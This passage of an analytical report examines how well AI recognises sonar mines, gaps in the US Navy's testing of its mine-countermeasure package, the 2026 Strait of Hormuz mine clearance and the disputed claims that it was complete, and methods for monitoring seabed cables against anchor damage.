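A heavy mine can sink into mud. If the half-metre mine in the shadow example sinks until only 10 centimetres show, its shadow shrinks from 2.6 metres to about half a metre, the same as the flat stone's. If it sinks completely, it casts no shadow. Lower-frequency sound goes deeper into mud but generally gives a less detailed picture.

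Currents and waves shape sand into ripples. Each ridge has its own highlight and shadow in a sonar image, and a mine lying between two ridges can be hard to distinguish from the pattern. On rocky ground the main problem is false alarms, because a boulder the size of a mine casts a shadow of about the same size.

Zhang's images cover mud, fine sand, gravel and rock, and the results also depend heavily on an object's shape. At 240 kilohertz, the software scored 0.900 for rings but only 0.423 for spheres. According to Zhang, this is because a ring has a hollow shadow that looks like little else on the seabed, while a sphere has a blurred shadow that sand ripples easily hide. Scores also varied with the sonar's frequency. For cones made of metal or similar materials, the score was 0.981 at 240 kilohertz and 0.665 at 450 kilohertz, although the second figure comes from very few examples.

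Zhang drew the training and test images from the same pool, so these scores show how the software performs in familiar conditions. He has left training on one type of seabed and testing on another for later work. Until someone does this, the difference between Zimmerman and colleagues' surveys is better evidence of how a change of location can affect performance.

The condition of the sensor can matter more than the choice of neural network. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation by a former Finnish naval officer, includes a study where models failed on sonar images from coastal waters because the sensor data were poor.

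New types of mine are even harder to find, because nobody has images of them. Software can fail even when a few images exist. In Zhang's collection, the 450-kilohertz set had only two cubes, and the software scored zero on them. Public data on mines are scarce. Gomes and colleagues list only one collection devoted to mines, and it has 1,170 items. Navies hold more data, but Zhang writes that early naval test collections typically covered a few types, such as the Manta and the Rockan, on flat sand.

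Like the ship classifiers, a mine-hunting network has no category for the unknown, so it may well label an unusual shape as clutter. Rapid retraining, which the US Navy wanted for the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, helps only after someone has found and recorded one of the new mines. If a navy surveyed a channel in peacetime, it can also look for mines without relying on their shape, by comparing the old and new images and inspecting whatever has appeared since. This works less well where storms move the sand.

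### Simulated images

Simulation could in principle supply pictures of any mine on any seabed. In *Physics-Informed Simulation Framework for Realistic Sonar Image Generation and Statistical Validation*, Basha and Nambiar (2026) measured how closely simulated sonar images resemble real ones. They placed models of sunken ships and aircraft in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and used a simulated lamp to cast the shadows instead of calculating how sound travels. They then added noise to the images and compared them with two public collections of real ones.

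Basha and Nambiar's main measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For fine texture, it stayed below 0.07 throughout. For brightness, it was 0.18 and 0.25 for aircraft in the two collections, and 0.54 and 0.92 for ships. They count anything above 0.7 as a poor match, and attribute the higher values for ships to the long, complicated shadows of the hulls.

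Shadows are an important clue for recognising mines, so a simulator's weakness in imitating them matters. But a mine is a small, simple object, and its shadow may be easier to imitate than a ship's. The comparison is also a fairly weak test of realism, because shuffling an image's pixels would leave its brightness distribution unchanged. A more direct test would be to train a network on simulated mines and try it on real ones. Zhang writes that networks trained only on simulated images often do badly on real ones, because simulators leave out things like repeated echoes and marine growth on the target.

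The US Navy's official tests face a similar difficulty. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) says that data from live trials are needed to show that a simulation matches reality. It found that the Navy has no coherent plan for digital test tools, partly because each shipbuilding programme pays for its own. The Navy agreed to draw up such a plan, but it also has too little live data on mine hunting.

### What the Pentagon has tested

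The US Navy's main new mine-hunting equipment is a package carried by the Independence class of littoral combat ships. These ships have aluminium hulls and must stay outside the minefield, so they send in a helicopter and an uncrewed boat. The table lists the public test findings on each part of the package, from DOT&E's reports and from Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026).

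| Part of the package | Task | Public finding |
|---|---|---|
| ALMDS, on a helicopter | Finds mines with a laser | Too few data to judge; low reliability before it entered service |
| AMNS, on a helicopter | Destroys mines | Too few data to judge; in 2016, could not destroy most mines in the Navy's scenarios |
| AQS-20C sonar, towed by an uncrewed boat | Finds mines by sonar | Operational test incomplete |
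| UISS, on an uncrewed boat | Sets off mines with sound and magnetism | Not suitable for operations; available 29 per cent of the time |
| Knifefish, an underwater vehicle | Finds mines, including buried ones | Removed from the package in fiscal 2024 |

The removal of Knifefish matters for muddy water because, according to DOT&E, it carried a low-frequency synthetic aperture sonar and belonged to a part of the package meant specifically for buried mines.

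The main trial took place in August 2022, when the Navy tested the package on dummy mines off Southern California. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, the office's yearly entry on the programme, found the trial good enough to show that a crew could control the different parts together, but it gives no detection probability or false alarm rate. Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, told Military Times that the equipment both overcounted and undercounted the mines, even in clear water. A system can do both if it mistakes rocks for mines in one place and misses mines in another. Without the trial data, outsiders cannot calculate either rate or tell whether the trial came close to the 29 independent encounters needed to prove a 90 per cent detection rate.

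In 2023 the Navy declared the package ready for operations. Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who oversaw the programme, credited "rigorous testing and evaluation", according to Seapower's *Navy Declares Initial Operational Capability of Mine Countermeasures Mission Package*. In the same fiscal year DOT&E called the testing inadequate to determine effectiveness. The Navy and DOT&E may have been applying different standards. Janes reported in 2021 that, according to GAO, the Navy had reduced its requirements for the package. Its parts now had to work and communicate with the ship, but no longer had to clear mines at a set rate. A package can meet such requirements without anyone measuring what share of the mines it finds.

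The Navy had planned to test in fiscal 2024 whether the package, including the sonar and its boat, could withstand a cyberattack, but DOT&E reports that the equipment was not available and the money for the test expired. A year later the Navy told DOT&E that it did not intend to run this test or the missing evaluation of the two helicopter systems. DOT&E had said in *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)* that it would report on the sonar's effectiveness once the Navy completed its tests, the last of which was the cyber test, so that report may never appear.

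In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that the package, together with the Navy's other mine-clearing units, could replace the older Avenger-class ships in the Middle East. The Avengers have wooden hulls and can work inside or near a minefield. Connell listed practical weaknesses of their replacement, including about five and a half hours of maintenance and calibration before a mission and a single crane with no backup.

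Mike Sparks, a retired captain who commanded one of the Avengers, told Military Times that he had been sceptical of the package but now expected it to succeed. He said there had been similar doubts about his own ship, which his crew proved wrong. Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026) reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, also defended it. Both men may know things that the public does not, but DOT&E could not reach a finding even with the fleet's own data.

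The public reports also do not separate the recognition software's performance from the effects of other equipment and conditions. If the package misses a mine, the cause could be the software, the sonar, the seabed or a search that broken equipment cut short.

### Predicting accuracy before a war

A commander could not use even a complete trial off California to predict how many mines the package would miss in the mud of another sea. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in June 2025, Carol Kuntz argues that the US Defense Department lacks the tools to make such predictions for military AI in general.

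Kuntz starts with the errors that AI makes even in fields where people have used it for years. These errors come from flaws in the training data, from the algorithm itself, or from users who misread its results. She expects more of them, with worse consequences, when the department uses AI in war. She argues that commanders therefore need to know in advance how accurate an algorithm will be in a given theatre against a given enemy. She finds that some individual programmes have excellent measures, but sees no sign of department-wide measures that would let a commander compare systems or predict how they will work together. She considers the department's official principles, which call for AI to be "reliable" and "governable" among other things, too general to fill this gap.

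CSIS's *Help Wanted* describes a need for such tools in the field, in the command centre and in wargames. On a mine-hunting mission, the analyst in the field has to judge one patch of seabed and needs to know how often the software is right about similar patches. The commander, who has to decide whether to send tankers through, needs to know what share of mines the software misses across the whole channel. That share depends on how much of the channel is mud, ripples or rock.

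Kuntz thinks the United States urgently needs military AI to deter China, but cannot use it responsibly in the most sensitive roles without being able to predict its effects. She proposes that the department's AI office and a few senior commanders, including those for special operations, the Indo-Pacific and Europe, spend a few years developing competing sets of tools. The defence secretary would then choose the most useful.

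The department can answer that its system is already demanding. *AI Safety* (Lewis 2019), written for the Navy, points to the department's strict requirements, testing, legal reviews of weapons and Directive 3000.09, under which senior officials review autonomous weapons. GAO reports that the Navy must also make operational tests as realistic as possible, with sailors from the fleet at the controls, and that DOT&E must approve the test plans. These rules have had real effects, including DOT&E's blunt public reports on the mine-hunting package.

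These rules do not fully answer Kuntz, because they govern how the department tests a system, whereas she wants to predict how it will perform in untested conditions. The review under Directive 3000.09 would probably not cover software that only labels sonar images for an analyst, because such software is not a weapon. Lewis himself wrote that the department had not yet taken the same concrete steps on AI safety as on AI ethics. The mine-hunting package shows another weakness, because the Navy could put it into service and then decline to finish the tests. According to GAO, programme managers largely pay for testing out of their own budgets and have to control its cost and schedule, so they have a reason to stop early.

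Policy in 2026 has given speed a higher priority. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, criticised a 30-day deadline for deploying new AI models and a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which it summarised as adopting AI now and building the necessary systems later. It warned that operators will bypass a model if nobody has identified how it fails. The criticism is about general-purpose models from companies such as Anthropic, not sonar classifiers, but the same department would have to pay for the tools that Kuntz wants.

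Mine-hunting software may be among the easier kinds of naval AI to test. Navies can map the seabed in advance and measure how often the software finds dummy mines on each type of seabed. During a real clearance, they could also drop a few dozen dummies into the channel and count how many the search finds. This would give the commander a detection rate for the equipment and water conditions that day. The rate would overstate the share of real mines found if the enemy's mines had been sinking into the mud for months or were of a type absent from the software's training data.

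## The clearing of mines from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2026 the US Navy had to hunt mines in wartime in the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The Navy used drones and divers, mostly at night and largely in secret. In early December the United States and Iran still disagreed about whether the strait was clear.

### From the first mines to the August announcement

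The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran later said it had responded by mining international and Omani waters. Even very old mines would have been a serious threat there. In April 1988 an Iranian contact mine of First World War design nearly broke the keel of the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Mine Gap* (2026). The United States retaliated by destroying or disabling half of Iran's working navy in a day. Iran's present stock is more varied. The Maritime Executive's *Hormuz and the Era of Assymetry*, by two retired Italian mine-warfare specialists, lists moored mines, bottom mines and self-propelled Chinese-made mines.

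A ceasefire began on 8 April. Three days later, two American destroyers started preparing for the clearance. Central Command (CENTCOM), the US military headquarters for the Middle East, said that month that underwater drones would take part.

Britain and France planned a separate mission with up to 15 countries. The main British contribution was the support ship RFA *Lyme Bay*, which left Gibraltar in May with autonomous mine-hunting equipment and more than 100 specialists (Schuler, 2026, *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*). The coalition would start work only after the United States and Iran agreed to restore free navigation. Iran offered to help with the clearance, but British and French officials doubted its ability and preferred to run the mission themselves.

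The coalition's mission was designed for peacetime and had three weeks at most of the conditions it needed. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, records that the two sides reached a memorandum of understanding in Islamabad on 17 June and that the United States ended the ceasefire on 8 July.

The American teams kept working while the two sides exchanged strikes. On 27 August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, announced that the teams had cleared the main shipping lanes. The work had taken four and a half months, according to *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026).

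### What the drones did and what the divers did

*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*, by Stephen N R, summarises the most detailed account, which people familiar with the mission gave to the Financial Times. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspicious object, a few divers could go out in an inflatable boat, swim up to it, attach an explosive charge and detonate it. Underwater robots could also destroy mines, but nobody has said how many mines the robots destroyed and how many the divers did.

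The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz* reports that Bill Hamblet, a retired US Navy captain, said a diver usually has to finish clearing a mine. The United States has reported no casualties from the mission.

The public does not know whether software or sailors picked the suspicious objects out of the sonar images, although AI would make the most difference at this step. Cooper credited "Navy divers, Navy SEALs, and U.S. air power" and mentioned neither drones nor AI, but he was speaking in a short video, so the omission proves little. It is fairly certain that machines carried the sonar and that people did at least some of the most dangerous work by hand.

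Three American ships that normally hunt mines in the Gulf had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June. They were probably the littoral combat ships whose mine-hunting package the Pentagon's testers could not judge. If so, the operation provides little evidence of how well that package works.

The Royal Navy's equipment shows that a navy can keep divers away from mines without much AI. *Lyme Bay* carried the Defender, a small underwater vehicle that an operator steers remotely. It fixes a charge to the mine, and the operator sets off the charge from a safe distance. Ukrainian forces already use the Defender, and the Royal Navy says it works particularly well on mines that float just below the surface.

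### Project AMMO and the Lionfish orders

The best public evidence of AI's part in the operation is a contract worth up to $99.7 million that the Navy awarded in late April to Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco company. The contract expands Domino's work on Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, links the award to the hunt for Iranian mines. Domino's software combines data from sonar and cameras. The Navy uses it to train recognition models, monitor how well they perform in the field and send out corrected versions.

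Domino says it has cut the time needed to train underwater drones to recognize a new type of mine from as much as six months to days. Thomas Robinson, its chief operating officer, said drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz in "a week rather than a year". The two claims differ on the old time, up to six months or a year, though the year may include more than updating the model. The Navy did not comment in time for Stone's article, and no independent measurement of either figure appears to be public.

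A large reduction is believable because training a network seldom takes months. Most of the old delay probably came from collecting and labelling images, approving the new model and installing it on the vehicles, and a shared software platform can shorten all of these steps. But faster updates do not show how well the updated model finds mines, and retraining still needs images of the new type of mine. The Navy may have had good images of older Iranian mines.

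The monitoring may be more valuable than the speed, but divers inspect only the objects that someone has flagged, so missed mines can go unnoticed, as missed submarines can during triage in a submarine hunt. Unless the Navy planted dummy mines in the strait, it will learn far more from its Hormuz records about false alarms than about missed mines.

Robinson also told Reuters that mine-hunting "used to be a job for ships" and is becoming one for AI. The Hormuz clearance is stronger evidence that the job is moving away from ships than that it is moving to AI, because the specialist ships were away but divers were still attaching explosives to mines.

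The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify* reported on 23 November that the Navy had ordered 82 more Lionfish, small underwater drones made by the American shipbuilder HII. The Navy already had 50, and HII now expects to deliver 175 in all, under a programme that could be worth more than $347 million.

HII calls the Lionfish "operationally proven", but it has not said where the new ones will go. The Lionfish also replaces an older vehicle, the Swordfish, so the Navy would probably have bought many of them without a war. The order is good evidence that the Navy wants more vehicles to carry sonar, but much weaker evidence that their software recognises mines well.

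Iranian media reported in September that Iran had captured two other American underwater drones in the strait, an HII Remus 600 and an Anduril Dive-LD. If the reports are true, Iran may have whatever sonar recordings and recognition software were on board. It could then study which shapes the software misses.

### Was the strait clear?

President Trump said on 18 August that the United States had removed or detonated all the mines, and repeated the claim a week later. Others made narrower claims, often about different areas. The main shipping lanes form a traffic separation scheme, which keeps inbound and outbound ships apart. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a multinational body, warns merchant ships about threats.

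| Who | When | Claim | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 25 August | All mines removed or detonated | International waters |
| JMIC | 25 and 27 August | Drifting or uncharted mines still a risk | In and near the traffic separation scheme |
| Cooper | 27 August | Iran's mines cleared | The traffic separation scheme |
| Shipping executives and security advisers | Early September | Confident that it is clear | Southern section near Oman |
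| A senior Iranian official | By early September | Only Iran knows where all the mines are | The whole strait |

Some of these claims are compatible. *Trump Says U.S. Navy Has Cleared All Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) points out that the Navy may have removed the known mines while surveys for unknown ones continued. Cooper's and JMIC's claims are harder to reconcile, because both described the traffic separation scheme in the same week. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) notes that JMIC kept its mine danger areas active and its threat level at "severe" after Cooper's announcement.

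Shipowners could not tell from experience whether those lanes were safe, because ships were avoiding them. In the week to 7 August, UKMTO counted 39 ships passing through the strait on AIS. Twenty-seven took a northern route, 12 took the southern route near Oman, and none used the traffic separation scheme. The count excludes ships with AIS switched off. CENTCOM has since directed ships through the southern section, so the many safe passages there are little evidence that the lanes Cooper declared clear are safe.

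There is also no reliable figure for how many mines Iran laid. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, said in June that there were about 80 in key shipping lanes. Yet the Financial Times could cite only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May, and analysts told it that satellite images showed no clear evidence for some of Iran's claims. Mines on the seabed would not usually be visible from passing ships or satellites, and the US Navy may have found dozens without announcing them. Alternatively, Iran may have laid far fewer than 80 and relied on rumour to deter ships.

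If there were 80 mines, a search with a 99 per cent probability of finding each one would still have a 55 per cent chance of missing at least one, by the same calculation as in the earlier residual-risk examples. For the word "all" to have less than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability of finding each mine would have to be almost 99.9 per cent. None of the laboratory results for recognition software comes close to that, although repeated searches with different sensors would help.

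Iran has reported several mine strikes since the announcement. On 31 August its Revolutionary Guards said a supertanker had hit two mines on an unauthorised route. In September Iran said another tanker, the *El Gaia*, had hit one. CENTCOM replied that the ship had been struck by an Iranian missile in August and an Iranian drone that weekend, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Denies Iran’s Claim that Oil Tanker Hit Mine in Hormuz* (2026).

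The dispute continued through the autumn. Israel National News' *CENTCOM chief declares* (2026) reported on 26 October that US forces had helped more than 3,000 ships through and were keeping the lanes clear. Days later the US military rejected further Iranian reports of mine strikes (Hilotin, *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'*). Iran then claimed that a cargo ship had hit a mine on 24 November (Press TV, *IRGC Navy renews warning as cargo vessel strikes mine*, 2026) and that two oil tankers had hit mines the next day.

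In 1988 the United States blamed Iran for a mine. In the *El Gaia* case Iran blamed its own mine, while the United States blamed an Iranian missile and an Iranian drone. Both versions make Iran responsible for the damage, so the dispute is about whether the water is safe. Iran wants ships to believe that only the routes it approves are free of mines, and the United States wants them to believe that the mines are gone, so neither is a reliable source.

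Damage reports do not always show whether a ship hit a mine. On 5 November the master of a tanker east of the Omani port of Khasab reported an explosion at the waterline on the port side. JMIC (2026) recorded it as an attack and gave no cause. A mine, a missile or a drone boat could have caused it. In August an unknown projectile had holed another tanker, the *Al Salam II*, just above the waterline. Experts could probably identify the cause of the November explosion from the hull and any fragments, if the owner let them look and published what they found.

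### How doubt affected ships, insurers and governments

War-risk insurance rose to as much as ten times its prewar price, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker. Traffic also stayed low. JMIC (2026) reported about 34 US-assisted passages a day in the four days to 11 November and far fewer by other ships, compared with about 138 ships a day in 2025.

Missiles and drones were also doing visible damage, so a shipowner who was certain there were no mines would still have had good reason to stay away. JMIC's advisory of 12 November lists four newly reported attacks on tankers and attributes three of them to unknown projectiles. *Swedish Club Urges Ships to Avoid Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the marine insurer The Swedish Club advised on 24 November against non-essential voyages because of escalating attacks, congestion and interference with navigation.

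The oil market reacted briefly to the clearance. Prices fell 5 per cent after Trump's announcement and returned to their earlier level as the strikes resumed.

Iran used doubt about the mines to bargain. In late November its army said that ships passing without co-ordinating with it faced greater risks and had struck mines. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran warns vessels to coordinate passage in Hormuz to avoid mines* reports that Iran offered to reopen the strait within 48 hours if America met its conditions, which included lifting the American blockade of Iranian ports. Iran had also discussed a joint mine-clearing project with Oman. If Iran knows where the mines are, it could clear them faster than anyone else, but shipowners would have to trust its claim that it had found them all.

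The American government moved from removing mines to attacking the launchers and boats that could lay them. On 30 August US forces struck rocket launchers on Iran's Larak Island that the military said were about to fire mines into the strait. Three months later they destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat before it could lay mines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CENTCOM destroys IRGC drone boat attempting to mine Strait of Hormuz*. Similarly, JMIC warned of drifting or uncharted mines in August, but by November it was telling crews to watch for "attempted mining".

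No public evidence shows that either government used force because of a wrong belief about mines. The two American strikes are the cases to examine, because they depended on a judgement about how the launchers and the boat would be used. If CENTCOM misjudged the boat, outsiders would have difficulty discovering the mistake, since the boat is gone. The mistake would also have changed little when both sides were already attacking each other, but in peacetime the same mistake could start the fighting.

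Wrong beliefs about the number of mines may have led to more expense and effort. If Iran laid only a handful, American divers spent months looking for weapons that mostly did not exist, and shipowners avoided lanes that were safer than they thought. Both responses were reasonable, because nobody outside Iran could know how many mines there were.

### What one operation can show

The operation shows that small teams with drones can search for mines at night in a contested strait for months, without specialist ships nearby and without any reported casualties.

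It does not show how many mines the teams missed. By early September, US forces had helped about 1,500 ships through the strait, and maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes. If each passage were an independent test, that record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk above about 1 in 500 per passage. At 2025 traffic levels, a risk of 1 in 500 would still mean a mine strike roughly every four days. The passages were also not independent, because ships following the same track do not test the water beside it. Without the number of mines destroyed and a measured detection rate, outsiders cannot tell whether ships passed safely because the recognition software worked well or because there were few mines.

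New mines make the result of the clearance even harder to judge. A tanker executive told the Financial Times that it would be easy to put a mine back because small boats cross the strait every night. Ethan Connell, the mine-warfare analyst who criticised the US Navy's new equipment, said Iran was "certainly trying to re-mine". If a ship hits a mine in a cleared lane in December, the clearance search may have missed it in July, or a boat may have dropped it the night before. Comparing new sonar images with those from the clearance could often show which happened, but only people with access to both could do this.

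### The case for specialist crews

Massimo Vianello, a retired Italian admiral, and Giovanni Giorguli, a retired master chief petty officer, draw on Hormuz to argue in *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force* that AI and autonomous vehicles do not remove the need for a dedicated mine-clearing force. A strait can be passable for warships and still closed to trade, because shipowners and insurers judge the risk for themselves. Reopening it to trade therefore requires convincing them that the risk is acceptable, as well as destroying the mines. Vianello and Giorguli think a credible specialist force, usually in a multinational coalition, can convince them fastest.

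In their earlier article for The Maritime Executive, they called for a gradual, balanced move towards autonomous systems, partly because of the legal and ethical problems of using robots at sea. Both men come from the profession they want navies to keep, but the American divers' work supports their argument. Someone had to decide what to do about each suspicious object, and often had to swim to it. These skills take years to build, so a navy that lets them lapse while waiting for better software cannot rebuild them in the first weeks of a war.

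Hormuz supports their argument about confidence less clearly. Shipping executives came to trust the southern section after a mission that used specialist divers but kept its methods secret. Most ships still stayed away, and a larger mine-clearing force would not have stopped the missiles. The argument is strongest for a strait where the shooting has stopped and mines are the main remaining danger. The British and French coalition was preparing for that situation, but the war was still going on in early December.

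## What investigations of damaged seabed cables show

In Hormuz, outsiders could not count the mines, so they had no way to check either side's account. Damaged cables leave better evidence. The owner knows the minute the signal stopped, a dragged anchor leaves a trail on the seabed, and since 2023 investigators have boarded several of the ships involved. Monitoring systems can help establish whether something touched the cable and which ship did it, but they provide very little evidence of whether the crew meant to.

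### Ways of watching a cable

A cable already works as a crude alarm, but only after it has been damaged. When an anchor cuts it, the signal stops, and the operator can find the break anywhere along the cable by sending a pulse of light down the fibre and timing the reflection.

Scoring ships by their AIS tracks is meant to give earlier warning. Software learns how each type of ship normally moves along a route and gives a high score to one that departs from the pattern, for example by zigzagging or turning back over a cable. Shore stations pick up AIS from tens of kilometres away, and satellites cover the open sea with some gaps. But AIS gives no information about the anchor, and a ship slowed by a dragging anchor can look the same on an AIS track as one slowed by engine trouble or the weather. In December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* slowed down while dragging its anchor through the Gulf of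 Finland. Its officers later blamed engine trouble and the weather, according to the *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025).

A helicopter crew or a drone with a camera can settle that by looking for a chain running from the bow into the water, but they have to come within a few kilometres and can check only one ship at a time. Seabed hydrophones can also detect ships that have switched AIS off, at ranges of up to tens of kilometres in good conditions, though often less in shallow water like the Baltic. As the laboratory tests showed, software is still poor at identifying individual ships by their sound.

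Distributed acoustic sensing (DAS) turns the fibre in a cable into a long row of sensors. A device on shore fires laser pulses into the fibre, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of the light back. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so light that returns after half a millisecond has come from 50 kilometres away. If an anchor shakes or pulls the fibre there, the glass stretches slightly, which shifts the returning light waves compared with those from the previous pulse. The device measures this shift every ten metres or so, so 100 kilometres of fibre acts as about 10,000 sensors.

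DAS has a limited range because the glass weakens the light. Over a round trip to a point 100 kilometres away, the light becomes about 10,000 times weaker, and only a tiny share of it scatters back in the first place. Most systems therefore reach about 100 kilometres. Long cables also contain amplifiers, which normally block returning light, so an ordinary DAS device cannot sense anything beyond the first one. The cables between Helsinki and Estonia are short enough to monitor from one end, but C-Lion1, which runs almost 1,200 kilometres from Finland to Germany, is too long.

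DAS also produces a lot of data. A cable with 10,000 sensing points, each taking 1,000 two-byte measurements a second, generates about 1.7 terabytes a day. Trawl nets, storms and passing ships also show up in the data, so picking out anchors requires a trained classifier. Few recordings exist of an anchor hitting a cable, but a company could make some by dragging an anchor over a disused cable.

| Method | Typical reach | Can it show that something touched the cable? | Can it identify the ship? |
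|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | Whole cable | Only if the contact does damage | No |
| AIS scoring | Tens of kilometres from shore; farther by satellite | No | Usually, if the broadcast is honest |
| Helicopter or drone | A few kilometres | No, but it can show that an anchor is down | Yes |
| Seabed hydrophones | Up to tens of kilometres | Perhaps, from the noise of the anchor | Seldom |
| DAS | About 100 kilometres, or to the first amplifier | Yes, if the classifier recognises the signal | Only together with AIS or a patrol |

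### Nordic Warden and Baltic Sentry

Nordic Warden is the main ship-scoring system in service in northern Europe. The Joint Expeditionary Force (2024), a group of ten northern European countries led by Britain, first used the name for a month of patrols by ships and aircraft. After the *Eagle S* damaged five cables on Christmas Day 2024, Britain activated the automated system under the same name.

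The UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats* describes software that combines AIS with other data to calculate the risk posed by each vessel that enters one of 22 areas, including parts of the English Channel, the North Sea and the Baltic. Staff from all ten countries in the force watch these areas from a headquarters at Northwood, near London. If the system rates a ship as a possible risk, it tracks the ship in real time and sends a warning to the ten countries and to NATO allies. A government then decides whether to call, inspect or board the ship.

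The announcement gives no detection probability or false alarm rate, and Britain does not appear to have published any since. Outsiders can learn only a little from later incidents. The bulk carrier *Vezhen* broke a cable between Sweden and Latvia within weeks of the activation, and a year later the cargo ship *Fitburg* dragged her anchor across nine cables. Published accounts of the *Fitburg* case start with a telecoms company's fault report, not a warning from Nordic Warden. Nordic Warden may have issued a secret warning that did not prevent the damage, or its 22 areas may not include that part of the Gulf of Finland.

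The operators have also entered ships from Russia's "shadow fleet" into the system to follow them closely. These are ageing tankers with obscure owners that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. Of the five ships in the main Baltic cases since 2023, only the *Eagle S* was one of these tankers. The others were bulk carriers, a container ship and a general cargo ship, so a list based on sanctions would probably have missed most of the ships that did the damage.

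NATO's Baltic Sentry, which began in January 2025, relies more on a visible presence. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, had promised more patrols after the *Eagle S* case (Fortune, 2024). NATO has added frigates, aircraft and naval drones, according to MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026). It is hard to measure whether this deters anyone, because damage is rare. If a sea averages two incidents a year, about one year in seven will have none by chance.

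A better test of Nordic Warden would be to run it on old AIS tracks of ships that lost or dragged an anchor. Most of these ships never hit a cable. Insurers keep records of lost anchors. The testers would have to leave out the famous cases, since the designers have probably studied them.

### Six cases

The table covers the best-known cases from 2023 to 2026, with their outcomes as of early December 2026.

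| Ship and date | Damage | First suspicion in public | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Newnew Polar Bear*, October 2023 | Gas pipeline and telecoms cables in the Gulf of Finland | Possible attack | Ship sailed on; Hong Kong later prosecuted the captain | Hong Kong dropped the main charge |
| *Yi Peng 3*, November 2024 | Two telecoms cables in the Baltic | Sabotage, possibly Russian | Ship waited at anchor for five weeks; short inspection | Swedish investigators could not determine intent |
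| *Eagle S*, December 2024 | One power cable and four telecoms cables | Sabotage by Russia's shadow fleet | Finland boarded and seized the ship | Appeal court sent the case back for trial |
| *Vezhen*, January 2025 | Telecoms cable between Sweden and Latvia | Sabotage | Sweden seized the ship | Prosecutors found no gross sabotage and released her |
| *Hong Tai 58*, February 2025 | Telecoms cable between Taiwan and Penghu | Damage by a Chinese-controlled ship | Taiwan detained the ship | Court found intent; captain got three years |
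| *Fitburg*, December 2025 | Two telecoms cables between Finland and Estonia | Sabotage | Finland seized the ship | Court found intent; captain is appealing |

### Finding the ship

In all six cases the authorities found a ship, often within hours. After the telecoms company Elisa reported a fault on 31 December 2025, the Finnish coast guard identified three ships, then narrowed the search to the *Fitburg*, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Prosecutes Captain and Bosun in Anchor Dragging Incident*. Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, reports that the drag mark on the seabed matched the ship's course and led back to the edge of Russian waters.

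The *Newnew Polar Bear* was missing an anchor when Finnish investigators identified it. According to an account quoted in Mok's *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (2026), they found a trail more than 80 kilometres long on the seabed and recovered the anchor. The Maritime Executive describes a case off Taiwan in which observers had already seen a ship zigzagging when the telecoms operator reported an outage. Taiwan announced that the ship was the *Hong Tai 58* only after stopping it. An AIS track can lead a patrol to the right ship even if the name on the track is false.

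These successes depended on a cable failing. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the *Fitburg*'s anchor chain crossed nine cables and a gas pipe but damaged only two of the cables. A system that detects only a lost signal would have missed eight of the ten crossings. DAS might have detected some of these, which is the best argument for installing it on short cables.

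All the cases also involve merchant ships on the surface. Roberts told the House of Commons Defence Committee that attacks by Russia's submarine forces are useful to Moscow partly because other countries cannot necessarily attribute them. GUGI, the Russian deep-sea directorate, works at depths of up to 6,000 metres with vessels that do not broadcast AIS signals under water. Investigators' good record of finding the ship may therefore be a poor guide to how well they could attribute a competent covert attack.

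### Accident or intent

Courts and investigators looked for intent mainly on board the ships. Prosecutors said the *Eagle S* had a worn brake on its anchor winch, a loose chain stopper, a corroded pin and a rusty securing cable attached to the wrong place. They accused the officers of knowingly neglecting the equipment and then failing to find out why the ship had slowed down, but did not allege that the officers set out to break cables or acted on anyone's orders. The Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025) attributes the loss of the anchor to a failure of the securing mechanism.

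The *Fitburg* had also left a Russian port and dragged an anchor for hours. But according to Demokraatti, the court found that its anchor lock worked and that the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg. A satellite or seabed sensor could not have shown the condition of either ship's lock.

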